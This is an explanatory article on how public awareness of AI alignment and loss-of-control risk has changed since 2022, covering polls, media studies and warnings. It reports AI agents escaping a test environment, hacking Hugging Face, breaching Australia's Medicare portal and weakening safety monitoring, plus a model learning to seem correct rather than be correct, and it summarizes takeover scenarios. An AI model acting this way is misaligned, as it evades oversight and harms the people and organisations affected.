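# Public awareness of AI alignment risk and its effect on trust in AI development since the early 2020s

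## What the risk is and what polls can measure

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. The worry behind it is that people might lose control of intelligent machines, a possibility raised by the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. For decades mostly specialists discussed the subject, but since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, warnings that advanced AI could escape human control have reached newspapers, opinion polls and election campaigns.

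Over the same years, many people have become uneasy about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, reviewed polls of the American public and found that concern consistently outweighs excitement, although many people say they feel both equally when a poll offers that answer. The warnings may have turned people against AI, but people also have other reasons to dislike rapid AI development, such as fear for their jobs, and someone can think AI is dangerous without ever having heard of alignment. Separating these explanations requires a fairly exact idea of the risk and of what polls can detect.

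### Alignment, loss of control and other harms

"Alignment" can also mean a property of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned system may be competent at doing the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that worked in training but failed outside it. Developers can also reward a poor substitute for what they want. In another experiment, training AI systems on human feedback about their answers made them better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones.

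Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Misalignment makes this more likely, but the system would also need the ability to evade human oversight, and people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do damage. Loss of control could also happen without misalignment if a person deliberately instructed a system to undermine human control. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time, while others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, said that AI systems did not yet have the required abilities but that these abilities were improving.

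An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human power over the future. Losing control of AI could lead to such an outcome, as could a nuclear war or an engineered pathogen. Humanity might recover from a milder loss of control, though only after serious harm.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control from governments, companies and researchers and found no agreed one. The international report's definition involves having no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: a "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily, a "bounded" loss of control that does great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" one that is permanent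 and as severe as extinction. A poll respondent who worries about AI getting out of control may be picturing any of these.

The more familiar harms of AI work differently, and all of them can happen while people are still able to switch the system off. In misuse, someone uses a system that follows instructions to do harm. Job loss can follow when a system works as intended and employers need fewer people. Bias means that a system treats some groups worse than others, for instance in hiring. False information may come from a system's own errors or from someone using it to deceive.

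Polls often don't separate alignment risk from other concerns about AI. AI Impacts, a research group, compared several American polls from 2022 and 2023. In one, 78% were concerned about malicious use of AI; in another, 46% expected AI to leave fewer jobs; in a third, 55% were worried about a threat to human existence. A journalist could report any of these as fear of AI, but only the third is close to the subject of alignment. When YouGov asked Americans in spring 2023 how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The question didn't specify how AI would cause this, so a person imagining a terrorist who designs a virus with AI could answer "very concerned" just as sincerely as a person imagining a system that resists shutdown.

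### From a warning to a change in behaviour

Awareness of the risk can reduce enthusiasm for AI only through several steps. Someone publishes a warning, and people hear it. Some of them believe it, and some of those believers rank the risk high among their concerns. Their trust in AI companies, the speed of development they prefer, or their behaviour may then change. The process can stop at any step, so a poll result for one step is poor evidence about the next.

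Asking people whether they have heard about AI reveals little about whether they have heard this particular warning. A better test of hearing is unprompted awareness, the share of people who name AI in reply to an open question, answered in their own words, about what could cause human extinction. Prompted concern is measured with a closed question, which describes the risk and asks people to pick from a list how worried they are. Some of those who tick "somewhat worried" will not have thought about the risk before the poll described it. Prompted concern is therefore nearly always higher than unprompted awareness, and it is a better measure of the belief link than of the hearing link.

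Salience is how high people rank an issue against other issues, for instance when deciding how to vote. People can worry about an issue without ranking it high. In the same YouGov polling, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

Trust, preferred pace and behaviour come last in the chain, and they need not move together either. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people's trust in particular institutions to develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported developing it, although research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had led them to expect that it would. Pollsters measure preferred pace by asking whether AI development is too fast, about right or too slow, or whether it should be slowed or stopped. Records of use and of votes are better evidence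 of behaviour than statements of intent.

Suppose a poll shows that people who worry about extinction also want slower development. Warnings may have changed their minds, or these people may have already disliked technology companies and found the warnings easy to believe, or they may be gloomy about most things. A survey experiment can separate these explanations by showing different texts to randomly chosen groups, so that differences in their answers can be attributed to the texts. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early one in 2018. One group read a message quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation. Their views on military AI spending and cooperation with China did not differ from those of people who had not read it. A test of one short message and two policy questions hardly shows that warnings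 never work, but it is a reason not to assume that they do.

### How to read a poll

The best surveys use a probability sample, which the pollster draws at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Many AI polls instead use an opt-in sample of people who volunteered for an online panel. These volunteers may not resemble everyone else, and PBS notes in a guide to polls that opt-in polls may come without a margin of error. Good firms try to adjust for this. For Zhang and Dafoe's survey, YouGov interviewed 2,387 panel members and kept the 2,000 who best matched a random draw from census data on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers so that people from under-represented groups counted for more than one person and others for less. These steps correct for the traits the firm measures, but they cannot fully correct for others, such as interest in technology,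 which may well affect both who joins an online panel and what they think of AI.

The margin of error, which Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe as "wiggle room", is the range within which the true figure probably lies. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people in the sample. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, and pollsters usually quote that value.

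The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) polled 805 adults by telephone in January 2023. The formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 805), or about 3.5 percentage points. Monmouth published 5.7 because it accounted for the design effect, the added variability that comes from weighting a sample to make it more representative. The 805 interviews carried about as much information as 300 from a simple random sample. Not every pollster makes this adjustment, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* (2016) warns that those who leave it out overstate their surveys' precision. It also notes that subgroups have much wider margins (about 8 points for 160 people) and that a change between two polls has a wider margin than either poll alone.

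This covers only sampling error, the error due to chance in who is selected. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and found real errors about twice as large as the stated margins. Some of the causes, such as guessing who will turn out to vote, do not affect polls about AI. But polls about AI also have no election result to be checked against.

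Wording can matter more than sampling. In January 2023, 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. In April of that year Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a question about good and harm to 2,444 Americans online, and 48% expected more good. These results don't show a fivefold rise in optimism, because Monmouth's interviewers had offered "about equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, which 46% chose, and the two polls also used different methods to find and question people. Measuring a trend requires the same question, the same answer options and, ideally, the same kind of sample. Hatz and colleagues put identical questions to random samples of local American officials in spring 2022 and spring 2023. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two surveys, but they could not rule out that something other than ChatGPT had caused the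 rise.

### Opinion before ChatGPT

Zhang and Dafoe's survey of June 2018 gives the fullest picture of American opinion before chatbots became widely used. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it; most of the rest were neutral. Fewer (31%) supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks, and 27% opposed it. When asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 26% expected it to be good and 34% bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction.

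Respondents did not see AI risk as pressing. At the start of the survey, each rated five of 15 global risks. Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports that, on average, they put the chance of harmful consequences from AI within ten years at 45%, level with synthetic biology and below every other risk on the list. Natural disasters were at 69% and cyber attacks at 68%. AI ranked second from bottom on expected impact, just above a failure to address climate change. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that people may have had serious fears about advanced AI but placed them more than ten years away. The item was also very broad, covering "intended or unintended" harm to people, the economy and the environment, which includes misuse and job loss as well as misalignment.

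A separate set of questions did distinguish between problems. Respondents judged how likely each of 13 was to affect many Americans within ten years, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it, on a scale from 0 to 3. Seven of them show the pattern:

| Problem | Average likelihood | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 2.53 |
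| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Technological unemployment | 62% | 2.50 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 |
| Hiring bias | 60% | 2.54 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 |

"Value alignment" described systems that unintentionally act against their users' values, for example by physically harming someone. "Critical AI systems failure" meant an accident that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and it ranked last of the 13 items in importance. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people rated it low because they thought it improbable. The importance scores are also very close together, as they tend to be when people can call everything important, so measuring salience requires a question that forces a choice.

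One good early measure of change over time comes from two polls by the Monmouth University Polling Institute. In spring 2015, the institute asked 1,005 adults how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". It repeated the question word for word in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared.

| Answer | 2015 | January 2023 |
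|---|---|---|
| Very worried about human existence | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| AI would do society more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Has heard "a lot" about recent AI developments | 12% | 35% |

The share of people worried about AI's threat to human existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. If the 2015 poll had the same design effect as the 2023 one, the margin of error on that change is roughly 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the 2023 interviewers asked the question right after one about a federal agency to regulate AI, which was not in the 2015 poll and may have made some people more worried. The rise could also have happened at any time in those eight years.

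Fear for jobs, by contrast, was already very high in 2015 and did not change. Existential worry could evidently grow without economic fear growing or people thinking worse of AI's overall effect on society.

It is less clear that hearing about AI caused the worry. Far more people had heard a lot about AI by 2023 than in 2015, but in both years they were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. Only about 120 people in that poll had heard a lot, too few to reveal a modest difference, and hearing news about AI in general is different from hearing a warning about losing control of it. Monmouth University (2025) announced that it would close the institute in July 2025, so another pollster would have to ask the question after that.

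## How the warnings reached the public, 2022 to 2026

In January 2023, before nearly all of the famous warnings, a Monmouth poll found that 55% of Americans were worried about AI's threat to human existence. ChatGPT had gained a million users within days of its release, but according to the Columbia Journalism Review, online news coverage only really picked up in January and February 2023, when the website BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content and Microsoft built a similar chatbot into its search engine, Bing. Those stories were about a new product, and the best-known warnings began that spring.

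### 2023: scientists and company heads

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), but no leading laboratory paused.

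The pause letter combined several fears. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". A reader new to the subject could have come away worried about any of these, so having heard of the letter is weak evidence of having heard about alignment. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written about the problem for two decades, gave a much more specific warning in *Time* magazine. He argued that a six-month pause was too little, because if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

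On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton's research on neural networks underlies most modern AI systems. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He warned about false images and lost jobs, as well as machines that might escape control.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not mention jobs or propaganda. It also did not explain how AI would cause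 extinction or call for a pause, which presumably made it easier for company heads to sign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judge it the most successful effort up to then to draw public and media attention to AI risk. Pollsters soon asked the public about the statement.

The company heads' warnings also gave critics a reason for suspicion, because saying that AI might end the world implied that it was very powerful, and these people were selling it. Kayser-Bril (2024), in *How Not to*, complained that many European media outlets had repeated an apocalyptic tale told by Silicon Valley chief executives without tangible evidence. Others, including Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the fear of extinction was premature, regardless of the motives of those who voiced it.

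In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about AI's potential for serious and even catastrophic harm. It named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk. An international agreement had mentioned alignment within a year of ChatGPT's release, though few people outside government would have read it.

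### 2024 and 2025: a lull, then longer arguments

According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, people then began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". The warnings continued. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. But political interest had cooled by February 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety.

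The next warnings were much longer than the statements of 2023. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI after losing confidence in its approach to safety, published "AI 2027" with four co-authors. Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, "AI 2027" lays out a sequence of steps from present chatbots to extinction. The scenario describes, month by month, how an imaginary company automates its own AI research and builds systems far more capable than the people supervising them. The company's researchers find evidence that its AI is misaligned, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company applies quick fixes and keeps racing, and its systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people keep control.

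Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so the systems acquire goals that nobody chose or can reliably inspect. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would pursue those goals and have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. Critics mostly attacked the step from "developers cannot fully specify a system's goals" to "everyone dies", arguing that a system with slightly wrong goals might still be containable.

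In October the Future of Life Institute published a second statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The last three are not AI experts, but they reach audiences that would not read a scenario about automated research.

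### 2026: incidents and insiders

In February 2026 an AI investor posted an essay on X, "Something Big Is Happening", which drew well over 100 million views (Stewartson, 2026, *AI could kill all humans!*). Kurtz (2026) presented it on the Fox News website as an apocalyptic warning, under the headline *AI out of control?*. But the passage he highlighted was about work, claiming that recent models could handle complex tasks by themselves and had made the investor's own expertise obsolete.

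Two months later, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The danger Anthropic described was mainly misuse by people, but this was a new kind of warning for the public because a company was limiting access to a product that already existed.

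Over the summer, the news was about AI systems doing things their developers had not intended. In one widely reported case, OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by using a computer. The agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many stories described an AI that had gone "rogue" and "escaped confinement". Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, objects that humans caused the incident, since OpenAI had deliberately disabled guardrails meant to block high-risk actions, as the technology site Ars Technica had reported. A science-fiction retelling of the hack also went viral, and Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, recalls a listener rebuking him for how he discussed it on his podcast.

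Another incident became public late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most from May or June. Days later the company described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

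On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the incidents would probably count as deviations, which people can contain fairly easily. None was a loss of control in the strong sense. But the AI systems did act outside the limits their developers intended, which is much closer to the alignment problem than job loss or deepfakes are.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors.

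The most widely seen warning came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* ran the story within hours and that the post had 104 million views by the next evening.

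Companies usually reject such accusations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction and that Musk had gone as high as 20%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not. Hubinger's agreement, which Hopkins considers the most important part of the story, is a plausible explanation. So are the incidents of the preceding months, which had given journalists and readers something to connect the warning to.

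Within days the subject was receiving wide media coverage. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened", and Vox ran the headline "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". The summary of the Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) said that low-level worries about civilisation and cyberattacks had turned into open alarm at the office and the dinner table. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation.

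Other writers doubted the messengers, much as critics had in 2023. Axios noted that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the attention paid to Coxon, who had spent only four months at Anthropic, distracted from the failure of American regulators. The marketing theory fits the company heads better than it fits Coxon, who had resigned and accused his former employer of recklessness. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the post left people anxious and with no idea what to do.

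On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to SmarterArticles, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Hassabis called the direction correct, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Two members of Congress had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

### President Trump's response

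President Donald Trump at first rejected the warnings, in the same week that the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown. When a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said he had none and was concerned about the United States failing to "win AI". Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things "that won't happen", SmarterArticles reports. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

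Trump's tone softened in the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same month, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details.

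On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. At least in these remarks, he no longer treated the risk as imaginary, but he did not accept the remedies wanted by those who warned about it.

### Who gave the warnings, and about what

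| Date | Warning or event | Who it came from | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Researchers, entrepreneurs | Forecast: propaganda, jobs, loss of control |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Researchers, company heads | Forecast: extinction, with no cause given |
| April 2025 | "AI 2027" | Former OpenAI employee and co-authors | Forecast: misaligned AI |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Two researchers at a non-profit | Forecast: misaligned AI |
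| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Researchers, public figures | Forecast: unsafe superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Existing ability: hacking |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI agent incidents | OpenAI, affected parties, the press | Event: agents exceeding their limits |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Company employees | Forecast: automated AI research |
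| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay | Insiders, company heads | Forecast: extinction, loss of control |

The warnings came roughly from academics first, then from company leaders, and then from incidents, though the stages overlapped. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the statement of May 2023, which committed them to nothing. In September 2026 company leaders were asking for limits on their own work. These requests are perhaps more believable because the leaders have more to lose from them, although a leading company might also gain from a slowdown that held back its rivals.

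The content of the warnings also moved from forecasts towards events. To accept a forecast such as "AI 2027", readers have to follow a long argument or trust the forecaster, which they don't have to do to accept that a government's health portal was breached. But an event proves much less, because an agent that temporarily gets past its limits is very far from a system that nobody can ever shut down. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported both that experts judged existing systems incapable of bringing about a loss of control and that recent agents had behaved in ways resembling the feared kind of rogue AI. Readers also depended on the companies for much of this evidence. The public heard about some incidents only after OpenAI chose to publish them, so the number of stories is a poor guide to the number of incidents.

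The incidents, Coxon's post, Amodei's essay and Trump's dismissal all reached the public within a few months, several of them within a single week. If public opinion changed in the autumn of 2026, comparing polls from before and after cannot show which of them changed it.

### What the news contained

A list of famous warnings can give the impression that people read about little else, and researchers who have analysed the news in bulk find a more mixed picture. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between January and May 2023. They read the headlines, developed a set of themes and assigned the headlines to them:

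| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% |
| Experiments, humour and unclassified | 84 | 13% |

The number of headlines per month rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. Danger was the most common theme. Its share was 47% at *The Times*, 32% at *The Guardian* and 50% at the *Daily Star*, and did not follow the newspapers' politics.

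However, "impending danger" covered much more than loss of control. One of Roe and Perkins's examples is a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Another, from *The Independent*, combined Musk's warning of "annihilation" with the news that he was launching a rival chatbot. They stopped collecting headlines on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so their figures largely exclude coverage of that year's clearest extinction warning.

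*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) got a very different result from 24,827 English-language articles published between January 2018 and November 2023. A language model classified the tone of 66% of the articles as neutral and 28% as positive, leaving about 6% negative. The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because headline writers try to attract attention, while the body of an article is usually calmer. A sober report that scientists fear extinction may well count as neutral in tone, even though it would alarm a reader.

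The sample matters too. About one in eight of the articles in Xian and colleagues' collection (3,076) came from two press-release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, and companies seldom issue press releases about the dangers of their products. National American newspapers were less positive than local and specialised outlets. Articles on business and new products were fairly positive, while those on regulation and security were neutral to negative. Coverage of regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May 2023, just after the White House had met the heads of large technology companies. The sentiment model behind these figures was trained on tweets and was right about 72% of the time on a standard test, so small differences deserve little weight.

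North American news about AI was more cautionary than news from China, India and the Middle East, though perhaps not because of AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI published by 12 English-language outlets in these regions between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to extract each story's "moral", the lesson it conveyed, and had human readers check a sample of the results. North American stories were more likely to carry lessons about risk, greed or bias and less likely to carry ones about progress or cooperation.

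Piper and Pearman then compared these articles with 4,000 others from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America, AI articles were less likely to be negative than articles on other subjects, with predicted shares of 33% and 41%. In the other regions, the shares were 13–15% for AI and 15–25% for other subjects. After Piper and Pearman accounted for general tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Unusually negative AI coverage therefore cannot by itself explain the American public's pessimism, at least for the period up to September 2024.

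These studies group warnings about losing control of AI under broader categories such as danger, caution or regulation, so they cannot show how often people read about that risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used a finer classification of AI risks developed at MIT and found that the amount of coverage differed significantly between countries for every category except privacy and security. How much people hear about a particular risk can therefore depend on where they live.

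The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, because coverage of other AI topics has grown even faster. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes and found that, relative to the others, some were gaining coverage, some were losing it and some came and went. The study appeared in February 2026, before the OpenAI incidents.

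### What people searched for

Search data give some idea of what people wanted to know more about. Trippenbach, of the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, examined search trends with colleagues. They found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low up to the autumn of 2025, despite the pause letter, the statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond to harms they can imagine happening to their own families, whereas extinction is abstract and unpleasant to think about.

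This explanation supports the campaign strategy they recommend, which is to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and the search data alone are thin evidence for it. Someone who had just heard about the subject might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "AI 2027" and never "AI extinction". People can also absorb a warning from a headline without looking it up. Still, three years of prominent statements seem to have led few people to search for the risk by its plainest name.

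According to a question posted on the forum LessWrong, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and then returned overnight to their earlier steady growth. One person suggested the cause was a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI, which opened on 6 June, but its dates match only partly. The increase began two months after "AI 2027" was published and ended more than a month before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, so neither is a likely cause. Such an abrupt start and end looks more like the effect of an institutional deadline or a quirk in the data than a public reaction to a warning.

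The clearest signs of reach in 2026 are the view counts on X, which exceeded 100 million each for the February essay and Coxon's post. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. The counts are still far larger than any newspaper's readership, and both pieces were posted from individuals' own accounts, without an institute to organise signatures or an editor to choose the story. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed Americans' awareness of the risk since December 2022, suspects that what it calls the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention around it made more people aware.

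## How many people know of the risk and how much it worries them

In summer 2026 the Existential Risk Observatory found that 34% of its American participants named AI, without prompting, as a possible cause of human extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues in a poll in late May and early June. These results are consistent because the polls measured different things, namely unprompted awareness, concern and political priority. Quoting only the 73% or the 6% would misrepresent how worried Americans are.

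### Naming AI without a prompt

The Observatory has measured unprompted awareness five times since December 2022. Each time, it recruited about 300 American adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website for paid studies. It asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" does not count.

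| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error indicates how much two samples typically differ by luck alone. For two random samples of 300 people, with shares p₁ and p₂, it is

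standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / 300 + p₂(1 − p₂) / 300)

If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors about one time in 20. The step from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, and the one from 7% to 12% only just exceeds that threshold. The last two steps are well above it. Over the whole period, awareness rose by almost nine standard errors.

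The Observatory suspects that awareness grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's release. Its figures are consistent with this but don't confirm it. Awareness rose 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025, a pace that would have added 3 or 4 points over the next eight months or so. The measured rise was 10 points, but the margin of error was about 7, so a true rise of 3 or 4 is just about possible.

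All these calculations treat the participants as a random sample of the population, but they opted in. If they follow technology news more closely than other people, every figure in the series is too high. A constant bias would have little effect on the trend, but nobody can check whether the bias stayed constant. The Observatory warns that some participants contradict themselves or do not take the questions seriously, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. The direction of the series is much more believable than any single figure in it. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the Observatory, likewise called the method rough but thought that awareness was robustly rising.

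Another weakness of a list of three is that each cause on it displaces another. Covid was a fresher memory in December 2022 than in 2026. If fewer people now think of pandemics, AI could have moved up their lists without anyone becoming more afraid of it.

Competition of this kind seems to affect the answers in other polls. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. Nuclear war came first (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). Republicans picked AI slightly more often than Democrats (18% to 12%), perhaps partly because 56% of Democrats used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities (2023) found a similar pattern when it asked for the single most likely cause in April 2023, with 6% of Republicans and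 3% of Democrats choosing AI. Overall, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

YouGov's 16% provides a rough check on the 24% the Observatory recorded four months later. YouGov's figure is lower even though it used a ready-made list, which reminds people of AI and so should produce a higher figure than an open question. Awareness may have grown in between, but the Observatory's participants were probably also more alert to AI than the general public.

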